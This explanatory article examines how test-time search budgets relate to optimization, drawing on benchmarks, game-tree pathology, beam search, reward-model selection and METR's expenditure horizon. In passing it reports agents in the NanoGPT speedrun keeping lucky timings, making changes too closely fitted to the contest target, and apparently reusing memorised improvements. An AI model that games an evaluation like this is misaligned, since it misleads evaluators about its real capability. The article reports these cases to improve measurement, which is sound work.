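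Larger models carried out longer tasks even when smaller ones were nearly perfect at a single step. A simple calculation suggests why. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Suppose that p is 0.99 for the 8-billion-parameter model in the budget example and 0.999 for the 70-billion-parameter one, and that each step takes one token. On a task with 300 steps, the smaller model's 62 chains include a correct one 96 percent of the time, and the larger model's 7 chains almost always do. With 1,000 steps, the chances are 0.3 percent for the smaller model and still 96 percent for the larger. (Real models can correct mistakes, but Sinha and colleagues also found that models without written reasoning make more errors after earlier ones.)

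### One attempt or ten?

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared serial and parallel search on a wider range of tasks. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test, and could submit answers repeatedly. The researchers then calculated how often each model would have succeeded if the same total number of tokens had gone to one attempt or been divided among two, five or ten.

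| Test | Total tokens | Success with one attempt | Success with ten | Ten attempts do better from about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |
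| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |

Software engineering requires many steps that build on one another, such as finding the relevant code, changing it and running tests. An attempt that ends too early achieves nothing, so dividing the budget among several attempts helps only if each gets enough to finish. A medical question often needs only a few thousand tokens, so the rest of the budget can go to new attempts.

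These success rates measure coverage, so a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The largest gains came on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where a user usually couldn't reliably tell which of ten answers was right.

The gain on HealthBench may also come partly from grading errors. A language model scored the answers, and compared with two stronger models, it rated 17 percent of them at least 0.2 points too high on a 0-to-1 scale and about as many too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but if one passing answer is enough, ten attempts give the grader more chances to pass a bad one. Such errors can't explain much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the same grader almost never accepted a wrong answer.

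Equal token limits didn't mean equal token use either. When models received no feedback on their answers, every HealthBench attempt and 98 percent of those on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. Ten attempts could therefore use tokens that one attempt would have left unused. This doesn't fully explain the gains, since 92 percent of SWE-Bench Pro attempts ended the same way, yet dividing the token limit among several attempts helped little on that benchmark.

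On all five tests, newer models tended to gain less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten attempts than with one, though the test included only twelve problems. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models make better use of a single long attempt. Newer models also succeed more often on the first attempt, which leaves less room for improvement.

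*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) made a smaller comparison, measuring time and energy instead of tokens. It gave a model either one attempt at each programming problem with long reasoning or eight attempts without it, and used public tests as a realistic way to choose among the eight. On one set of problems, the two methods were almost equally accurate, but the eight attempts took less than half the time and energy. On another, the single attempt was more accurate and also faster. On a third, the eight attempts were slightly more accurate and took about as long.

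### Larger tasks also take more tokens

A system may use more FLOPs because it searches harder or because its task is larger. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) proposes separating the two by comparing the cost of the computation with what a person would charge for the same task.

Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. An AI system that spends $2 on a one-hour task and $16 on an eight-hour task costs 2 percent as much as the person both times. Greenblatt would not call this eightfold increase inference scaling, because the larger task takes more work. If the system instead spends $16 on the one-hour task, its cost rises to 16 percent of the person's. Such increases can't continue for long, because the system eventually costs more than the person it would replace.

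Greenblatt expects a given model's costs to rise in proportion to the length of the task at first, then much faster as the task approaches the limit of what the model can do. In fields where answers are easy to check, for example, completing tasks twice as long might take eight times as much computation. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models completing longer tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost, but the graphs in the post use invented data.

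In a reply, Toby Ord pointed to measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI agents can complete. For some models, the task length at which they succeeded 50% of the time grew at least as fast as the fifth power of the computation, so doubling the computation allowed tasks at least 32 times as long. Ord also noted that the curves for several OpenAI models cross, so a newer model needs less computation than an older one for some task lengths and more for others.

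Greenblatt replied that METR's curves show what an agent has achieved if someone stops it early, and Ord agreed. An agent that knows its budget is small might work differently and achieve more. The curves therefore don't show the lowest cost at which a model can complete a task of a given length, which Greenblatt's distinction requires.

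## When does more search give worse results?

A larger search budget can leave the user worse off. In best-of-N sampling, drawing more candidates can't lower the selector's top score, since the best of 100 scores is at least as high as the best of the first 10. But the candidate with the higher score may serve the user's real goal less well.

### A selector with rare, large errors

Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are worth 8 points to the user, one in 1,000 is worthless, and the rest are worth 5. The selector gives the worthless answers a 10 and scores all the others at their true value.

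| Samples | Chance of selecting a worthless answer | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1% | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

As the number of samples grows, the selector's score keeps rising, but the true value peaks at about 7.65 with 35 samples and then falls sharply. The selector misjudges only 1 answer in 1,000, but a large search is very likely to find one of these. The selector ranks such a worthless answer in the top 0.1 percent, which counts as about 10 bits of optimization, but it counts as zero by the user's ranking because it is the worst possible outcome.

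Worse results can therefore mean that the system optimized harder for the wrong target. The budget then still passes the test of order if we measure optimization by the selector's ranking. But results can also get worse because the extra computation made the choice more random or repeated earlier work. In that case, more search did not mean more optimization by any ranking, and the budget fails the weakest of the four tests.

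### Machine translation

A neural translation program writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. A translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the program looks for the most probable translation. It can't check them all, so it uses *beam search*, which keeps the n most probable partial translations, extends each with every possible next token, and again keeps the n most probable. The search budget is n, the *beam size*.

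*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) reports that older translation programs, which pieced sentences together from stored phrases, benefited from beams of 100 to 500. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) tested neural programs on eight language pairs and found that the best beam size was smaller, ranging from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. In almost all cases, beams larger than the best size gave worse translations, mainly because the translations got shorter. Dividing each score by the length of the translation helped, but quality still dropped once the beam exceeded 30 to 50.

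In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched until they had found the most likely German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. This exact search is possible because each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the program can drop any partial translation that is already less likely than the best complete one found so far. The table gives translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the output matches a human translation.

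| Search | Likeliest translation missed | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam size 1 | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam size 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most likely translation was no text at all. A simple calculation suggests how. If the model gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 60 percent, the whole translation has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. An empty translation takes only one step, stopping immediately. If the model gives that step a probability of 1 in 10,000, the empty translation is more likely than the good one. A beam of 10 misses the empty translation because stopping is not among the ten most likely first steps.

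The objective has flaws besides its effect on length. When Stahlberg and Byrne ran the exact search on a subset of the sentences with scores divided by length, the translations came out at about the right length, but their BLEU score was 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of an ordinary beam of 10. They concluded that such programs need "just the right amount of beam search errors". Cohen and Beck, in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, describe the same pattern in summaries and image captions, where wider beams find more likely text that tends to be rated lower.

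This is a clear case of optimizing harder for the wrong target. The exact search found the translations with the highest probability under the model, and search effort correctly measured how hard the system optimized for probability. The translations got worse because probability was a poor proxy for quality.

### Reward models

Chatbots normally sample their text instead of searching for the most likely answer, which avoids the empty translation. Best-of-N brings back a similar risk if a reward model selects the answer. In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) had four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters write 256 answers to each question in seven test sets. They then repeatedly drew up to 128 of these at random and selected one by majority vote, with a reward model, or with an oracle that always recognizes a correct answer.

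As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose toward 100 percent on some questions and fell toward zero on others. One would expect accuracy to fall when the reward model gives its highest score to a wrong answer, because that answer may not appear among a few samples but almost certainly will among many. An average over a whole test set can hide these declines because gains on other questions usually outweigh them.

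Drawing more samples sometimes fails to make a system more accurate. For each test set, Wang and colleagues compared the number of samples that gave the best overall accuracy with the number that was best for each question. They used a reward model to select answers to problems from AMC, a mathematics competition. For two of the four models tested, the best numbers for individual AMC questions averaged more than four times the best number for the whole set. Since no question could have a best number above 128, overall accuracy for those two models must have peaked at 29 samples or fewer. Any samples beyond the peak raised the reward model's scores without improving overall accuracy.

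### Minimax with an unreliable evaluation

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proved that in an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes the choice of move less reliable, an effect now called *lookahead pathology*. Game programmers at the time took it for granted that a deeper search would make up for mistakes in the evaluation function. Every position in these games is a win for one side or the other, and wherever a choice matters, m of the moves are right and n are wrong. The evaluation function makes random errors that are independent from one position to the next. For nearly all such games and error patterns, as the search gets deeper, the chance of choosing a right move approaches m/(m + n), the chance of picking one at random. The theorem doesn't apply to searches that reach the end of the game, because they don't need estimates.

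Take the simplest case, with two moves in every position, and suppose the evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, 10 percent of the time. Working through the tree gives these figures:

| Depth (plies) | Both moves get the same value | Right move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 86% |
| 4 | 37% | 77% |
| 6 | 48% | 67% |
| 8 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 64% | 53% |

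Errors build up because minimax takes the lowest value wherever the opponent is to move. If White wins against both of Black's possible replies, and each reply has a 10 percent chance of being evaluated wrongly, the search scores the position as a win only when both evaluations are correct, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. The error rate is therefore 19 percent one ply higher in the tree. After enough plies, the two moves usually get the same value and the program has no basis for choosing between them.

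This search gets worse at pursuing any target as it gets deeper, whereas the exact search for translations gets better at pursuing a bad one. From depth 1 to depth 10, the number of leaves rises from 2 to 1,024, while the KL divergence from a random choice falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.003. Ranking these searches by plies or positions would therefore reverse their order by how hard they optimize.

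### Why chess mostly escapes

Nau noted that chess and checkers did not seem to suffer from this problem, and in Heinz's matches the version of Fritz that searched deeper always won. The most common explanation, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), is that the values of nearby positions in real games depend on one another. A player who is a queen ahead is usually still ahead a few moves later, whatever the opponent replies. In Nau's trees, by contrast, a won position can be next to a lost one at every move.

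Nau looked for the cause in a game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The players take turns cutting a board of random ones and zeros in half and discarding one part, and the last remaining square decides the winner. A sensible way to evaluate a position is to count the ones. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau showed that deeper search tended to help when at most seven moves remained, but increasingly hurt in longer games, even though the count becomes much more accurate toward the end. *On Game Graph Structure and Its Influence on Pathology* (1983) reports that deeper search stopped hurting in a class of pathological games when Nau changed the rules so that several paths could lead to the same position, as they can in chess.

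Later work suggests that the protection is incomplete. Nau, Lustrek and colleagues (2010) found situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle (a sliding-tile puzzle) in which looking further ahead led to worse decisions. They traced the effect to many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct values. In the table above, the effect appears even with two moves per position, but the evaluation function there has only two values.

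### Averages that converge

Monte Carlo tree search averages the values below each move instead of taking the lowest, but more search can still make its choices worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested UCT, a widely used version without a neural network to suggest moves. They invented games 50 plies deep in which they could set the *critical rate*, the chance that any move other than the best throws away a win. For each combination of settings, UCT played 500 games with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations.

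When every wrong move lost, more search led to worse decisions, whatever the other settings. At a critical rate of 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a search that explored widely. At 0.5 it almost never happened.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that UCT can get worse with more search even if its evaluation function is perfect. Suppose there are two moves in every position and each wrong move loses. The right first move leads to a won position and the wrong one to a lost position. One ply further on, all the positions below the right move are wins, compared with 50 percent below the wrong move. The shares are 50 and 25 percent on the next ply, and 75 and 62.5 percent on the one after that. The gap halves with every ply, and with 35 moves per position it would shrink 35-fold. If the search spreads evenly over the tree, most of its positions come from the deepest plies,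 so the average evaluations of the two first moves become almost equal.

The proof requires the constant that controls exploration to be extremely large. For a search of N positions, the constant must be at least √(N³/(2 ln N)), which is about 8,500 for N = 1,000. In the experiments, however, the problem appeared at much lower values.

Chess looks vulnerable by one measure, since 40 to 50 percent of the positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan judged with Stockfish had a critical rate above 0.9. Programs like AlphaZero still improve with more simulations, likely in part because their prior keeps the search from spreading evenly. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect occurs in real games. Where it does occur, it is another case of computation that doesn't optimize, because the search can no longer distinguish good moves from bad ones even when every evaluation is correct.

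### Reasoning that goes on too long

A language model that reasons at length has no separate selector, so it is harder to tell why its answers get worse. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced three small reasoning models to reason for longer. Whenever a model tried to finish, they replaced the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "Wait". In one example, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at 15,980 tokens. They found a similar rise and fall in all three models on all three sets of mathematics problems.

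They attribute the whole curve to growing randomness. In their simplified model, answers lie along a line and follow a normal distribution, and the reward is a bell curve centered on the correct answer. If the typical answer is wrong, spreading the answers out at first puts more of them near the correct one, but spreading them further leaves fewer there. The average reward peaks when the variances of the answers and the reward curve add up to the square of the distance between the typical answer and the correct one. The answers did become more varied with each "Wait", as the model predicts. On this account, even the early gain didn't come from better reasoning. But the curve would look the same if early rechecking fixed mistakes and later rechecking introduced them, so its shape alone can't show which explanation is right.

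Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, give evidence that the accumulated text causes the loss of accuracy. They also made small models continue with "Wait", but each new round of reasoning drew only on the question, the first round and the shortest round since then. They kept the shortest because earlier studies had found that correct solutions tend to be shorter. Accuracy stayed stable over many rounds and exceeded the best result from ordinary forced reasoning. In their view, long and partly contradictory reasoning overwhelms the model's attention, and its output becomes repetitive. If that is right, accuracy fell in these experiments because the extra computation interfered with the task, not because the models pursued a bad goal more strongly.

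### Reasoning about the wrong problem

Longer reasoning can also lead a model consistently to wrong answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but the researchers added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent on the questions with probabilities and to about 80 percent on those with code.

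Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractions and tried to use everything in the prompt. In a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning shifted models from sensible assumptions to plausible but irrelevant clues, and a few worked examples largely corrected this. Both cases look more like optimization for the wrong target than like wandering, but there is no selector's score to check, so that judgment rests on reading what the models wrote.

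The decline depends on the task and the model. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the questions with probabilities, and it improved on the questions with code when asked to reason more. No model got worse on standard arithmetic tests.

A commenter on a LessWrong post about the study suggested that confusion might cause both the long reasoning and the errors. This is a serious problem for one of the study's two methods, in which the team sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter and longer ones. DeepSeek-R1's steepest decline, from 70 to 30 percent, appeared only with that method. The objection is weaker against Claude Opus 4's decline, which also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves and compared the averages for each budget.

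All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. McFadyen and colleagues' tests suggest that newer models make better use of a single long attempt, so the problem may have shrunk.

### Returning to the same answers

Many systems have a model revise its answer repeatedly, which should let it build on earlier ideas. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) studied how often this process gets stuck in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*. They tested three methods: answering again from a summary of earlier work, criticizing and revising the last answer, and combining several earlier answers into new ones. They ran each method with three models on three sets of mathematics problems and games, for 27 combinations in total.

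The team grouped answers by similarity of meaning and looked for *attractors*, groups that a run is unlikely to leave once it enters them. On average, 53.8 percent of runs entered one within the first four rounds. For the summarizing and revising methods, which continued for 60 rounds, the figure was about 44 percent. In those runs, most of the budget went to variations on answers the model already had.

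An attractor is harmless if it contains the right answer. To estimate how often attractors contain only wrong answers, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question that both ended in attractors. In 15.4 percent of the pairs, one attractor contained a correct answer and the other contained only wrong ones. So at least 7.7 percent of attractors contained only wrong answers even though the model could have reached a correct one. Results in these runs level off instead of getting worse, so the number of rounds overstates how much the system optimized.

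Switching at random between three models made runs 21.2 percentage points less likely to get stuck early, with the same number of model calls. Coverage rose above that of an equal number of independent attempts, which had not happened consistently when a single model revised its answers. But correct answers were also lost more often when models were mixed, and in the combining method the strongest model alone gave better final answers than a fixed mixture. Accuracy improved only when Rance and colleagues adjusted the mixture during a run to balance finding new answers against keeping correct ones, and the gain was a little over 2 percentage points on two of the test sets. They did not test the most advanced models or tasks with outside feedback, such as the results of running code.

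## How should a search budget be reported so that it says something about optimization?

Neither a budget nor a score means much without the other. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents lay out analog circuits, GPT-6 Astra used 11.2 million tokens per task and averaged a score of 0.748. GLM-5.3 used 34.5 million, about three times as many, and averaged 0.478. Even together, a budget and a score give only one point on the curve of score against budget, so a reader can't tell how the system would have scored with more or less search.

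### Why one point is not enough

*AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write tasks for training other models. Kimi-k3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes. The extra time mostly helped it get the difficulty right, because an agent can only find out how hard a draft is by having the target model attempt it. The group of tasks it did best on also changed with the budget.

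The budget can also determine which of two systems looks better. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, on Terminal-Bench. When the slower harness got more time, most of the difference in scores disappeared. The paper calls any fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point". *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) plots the results of two ways of selecting answers against the tokens each used, since equal numbers of samples can take different numbers of tokens. In some of its tests the two curves cross, so neither method is better at every budget.

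In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown proposed evaluating models by plotting their performance against compute. He also proposed updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use.

### What a curve can tell

In July 2026, METR listed the measures that one can take from such curves. Some need only the agent's curve, s_A(x), which gives its score after spending x. Others also need a human's curve, s_H(x). Spending can be money, tokens or time, but a comparison with people requires a common unit, usually dollars. Here is an invented pair of curves:

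| Spending | Agent's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30 | 0 |
| $100 | 50 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 60 | 50 |
| $3,000 | 62 | 62 |
| $10,000 | 63 | 75 |

The main measures on METR's list would then have these values:

| Measure | Value in the example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | 50 points at $100 | Achievement |
| Score at the plateau | About 63 points | Achievement |
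| Spending at fixed score | $100 for 50 points | Effort |
| Returns to spending | 10 points for going from $100 to $1,000 | How achievement depends on effort |
| Human spending for the same score | $1,000, to match what the agent does with $100 | Achievement, in units of human effort |
| Human cost divided by agent cost | 10, at 50 points | Relative effort for equal achievement |
| Largest saving over human labor | About $1,700, if the agent spends $1,000 | Relative effort, in dollars |
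| Expenditure horizon | $3,000 | Effort up to which the agent achieves at least as much as a human |

(The saving assumes straight lines between the rows of the first table.)

A score at one fixed budget is enough if scores level off early as the budget grows. Deliberately setting a low budget can also be useful. METR cites a case in which success rates without a token limit were so high that evaluators could no longer estimate the length of task the models could handle.

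The spending needed to reach a fixed score can be measured only for systems that can reach it. METR sees some reason to think that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. If so, this measure doesn't capture all progress, as it would if each new model only made every score cheaper by the same factor.

A search budget comes closest to measuring optimization when the report also shows how much results improve as the budget increases. These improvements are hard to compare in points, because going from 80 to 81 may be much harder than going from 50 to 51. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, avoid this problem by using only the order of the scores. They compare an agent's best solution at one budget with its best solutions at other budgets in separate sessions, and convert the results to Elo ratings.

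Independent sampling provides a natural baseline for judging the returns to a larger search budget. As in Christiano's toy model, taking ten times as many independent samples adds exactly 400 Elo points, whatever the task, provided that scores vary continuously. An agent that gains more than this from ten times the budget is benefiting from its earlier work, while one that gains less would do better by making fresh attempts.

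Liu and colleagues ran four agents on 14 open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but in the pooled results all four gained less than that at the largest budgets. On a packing puzzle, the team split 100 million tokens into three sessions, based on the point where the rate drops below 400. The best of the three was 264 points better than one long session and 355 better than the best of ten short ones.

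### The expenditure horizon

METR defines the expenditure horizon as

sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. If the agent is ahead at first and the human overtakes it only once, the horizon is the budget at which the curves cross.

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) applies the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

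To draw the human curve, METR asked two prolific contributors how long six of their improvements had taken. Their answers totaled about 140 hours, for a total speedup of 9.8 percent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each improvement from its code, and raised those estimates because they were lower than what the contributors reported. From the two sources, METR estimated about 16 hours for each 1 percent. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

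Six models then tried to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds, each with up to five days and $10,000. Experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so a budget counted in tokens would have left out most of the search.

The first results overstated the improvements, because training times vary from run to run and an agent that tries many variants and keeps the fastest will often keep a lucky measurement. METR therefore reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. After the reruns, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had no improvement left, which gives them a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5 percent. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 variants, most of them permutations of a few settings, and achieved a speedup of about 1 percent.

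These amounts are small next to the roughly $250,000 of human labor that METR estimates went into the speedrun. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the contest's target. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5, so the experiment is better evidence about the measure than about what current agents can do.

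The horizon depends heavily on the human curve. METR recalculated it for two other assumptions about the cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1 percent speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Between the first two rows, the assumed human cost rises 2.5 times and Opus 4.8's horizon rises 27 times. METR says the ranking of the two models is "roughly preserved", but it reverses in the first row. METR warns that the measure becomes unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, because a small error in either curve then moves the point where they cross a long way.

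The horizon has no finite value if the agent is ahead at every budget, which will happen more often as agents improve. METR notes that the ratio of human to agent cost at a fixed score still works in that case. A horizon of $0 is also ambiguous, because it applies both to an agent that achieves nothing and to one that is always slightly less cost-effective than a person.

The horizon also doesn't account for what a model learned in training. In preliminary runs that started from a 2024 record, models used later contestants' improvements, apparently from memory, so METR excluded those runs. It found no sign of such knowledge in the main experiment.

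### How far the curve has to go

A curve that stops too early has much the same problem as a single score. McFadyen and colleagues, who compared one long attempt with several shorter ones, also measured how much performance is missed at the budgets evaluators usually choose. They ran Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. They then added existing results from two cybersecurity tests, one with 71 short hacking tasks and one with a simulated attack on a company network, which brought the number of models to 12.

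The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token budget to the largest one tested. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the highest as the starting point.

| Test | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
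| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that the gain on TerminalBench is small because the budget rose by little more than a third. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about as much as on FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget nearly doubled and the gain was still tiny. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

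To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget. If y is the score in percentage points, the slope at the end is

(y at the limit − y at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

and they call the curve flat if this is below 1 point per tenfold increase. A score that rises from 60.0 to 60.2 in the last doubling has a slope of 0.7 and counts as flat, while one that rises to 60.4 has a slope of 1.3 and doesn't.

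By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off earlier, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

A flat curve may reflect the test procedure more than the model. On HealthBench, using more tokens hardly helped, but letting models submit further answers raised the score by 14 points over their first submission. It is also risky to assume that a plateau is near. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that the researchers who studied scaling on METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, expected the curves to level off soon, but with more data they did not.

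These curves also have a selector built in, because McFadyen and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions is correct, even when the model gets no feedback and later replaces the right answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered success rates on most of the benchmarks, especially HealthBench.

The budget affects estimates of progress as well as scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models manage tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length is about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. For example, if the estimated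 task length doubled every eight months at the smaller budget, it would double every five months at the larger one.

The likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens needed grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished the simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models are most likely to succeed at such tasks, so a low limit lowers their scores the most.

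McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets and comparing generations of models at equal budgets over the same wide range. Where possible, evaluators should separate three kinds of gain: solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, and solving them with less compute. They should also describe the procedure, including how many answers a model may submit and what feedback it gets. But of 61 published sources the team checked, including research papers, developers' reports and leaderboards, 42 gave no token budget and 28 did not say how many submissions each attempt allowed.

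### Counting in samples of a reference model

Benchmark points and dollars of human labor are both awkward units. Another option is to choose a reference model, measure its coverage curve, and report any other system's result as the number of samples the reference model would need to match it.

The SWE-bench Lite results of Brown and colleagues are enough for an example. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct can serve as the reference model. It solved 29.6 percent of the problems with 5 attempts and 56 percent with 250, and the 43 percent of the best single-attempt system lies 51 percent of the way between them. If coverage grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples between those two points, the equivalent number is

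5 × (250/5)^0.51 ≈ 36 samples

An exponentiated power law through the same two points gives about 35, so the choice of curve matters little here. The last column of the table shows the cost of one attempt as a multiple of the cost of one attempt by the reference model.

| System, one attempt per problem | Problems solved | Equivalent samples | Price in reference attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 1 | 1 |
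| GPT-4o | 24.0% | 2.6 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 3.5 | 24 |
| Best system of the time | 43% | 36 | Unknown |

The third column shows how much each system achieved and the fourth shows how much effort it took, both measured in attempts by the reference model. Each system made one attempt, so counting attempts would rate them as equal. GPT-4o's attempt achieved as much as 2.6 attempts by the reference model but took as much effort as 18.

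The measure assumes perfect selection because it is based on coverage. With a realistic selector, the reference model would need more than 36 samples to solve 43 percent of the problems, if it could at all. The equivalent number of samples therefore understates what the single-attempt system achieved.

It also holds only for one set of problems and one reference model. The Pythia models, for example, couldn't serve as a reference on CodeContests because they solved none of the problems.

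For some problems, no finite number of samples from the reference model is enough. DeepSeek's model, the reference here, failed to solve 44 percent of SWE-bench Lite in 250 attempts, so a system that solves 60 percent can only be reported as equivalent to more than 250 samples. Below 56 percent, the same difficulty can be hidden by comparing average solve rates. The best system's 43 percent may include problems that the reference model would never solve, and its equivalent would still be 36 samples.

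For tasks with continuous scores, Liu and colleagues' yardstick gives a simpler conversion. Best-of-n beats a single reference sample with probability n/(n + 1), so a system that does so with probability s has the same win rate as best-of-n with n = s/(1 − s). A system that wins 90 percent of the time therefore matches best-of-9. Best-of-9 has an expected optimization power of 4.1 bits, which is a rough estimate for the system when the reference model's base policy is the default.

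### An example report

The table describes Brown and colleagues' SWE-bench Lite experiment in the form the evidence supports. The totals are calculated from the figures in their paper.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | The 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite |
| Base policy | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with Moatless Tools, an open-source program for navigating and editing code; temperature (the setting for randomness) 1.6 |
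| Selector | The benchmark's own tests; for 34 problems with unreliable tests, the majority result of 11 runs |
| Allocation | 250 independent attempts per problem, with no information shared between them |
| Compute for writing the candidates | $1.80 per problem, or $540 in total, at 2024 prices; FLOPs unknown |
| Compute for selection | About 160,000 runs of the tests, if every candidate was tested; cost unknown |
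| Compute for choosing settings | Trials of four temperatures on 50 of the same problems; cost unknown |
| Training compute | Unknown |
| Curve | 15.9% solved with 1 attempt, 29.6% with 5, 56% with 250 |
| Slope | 15.5 points per tenfold increase between 5 and 250 attempts |

Total compute is the sum of the three test-time rows, but only the first has a price, $540. The 34 problems with unreliable tests account for more than half of the test runs because each of their candidates needed 11 runs. Writing "unknown" is better than leaving out a row, since a reader would otherwise mistake $540 for the cost of the whole search.

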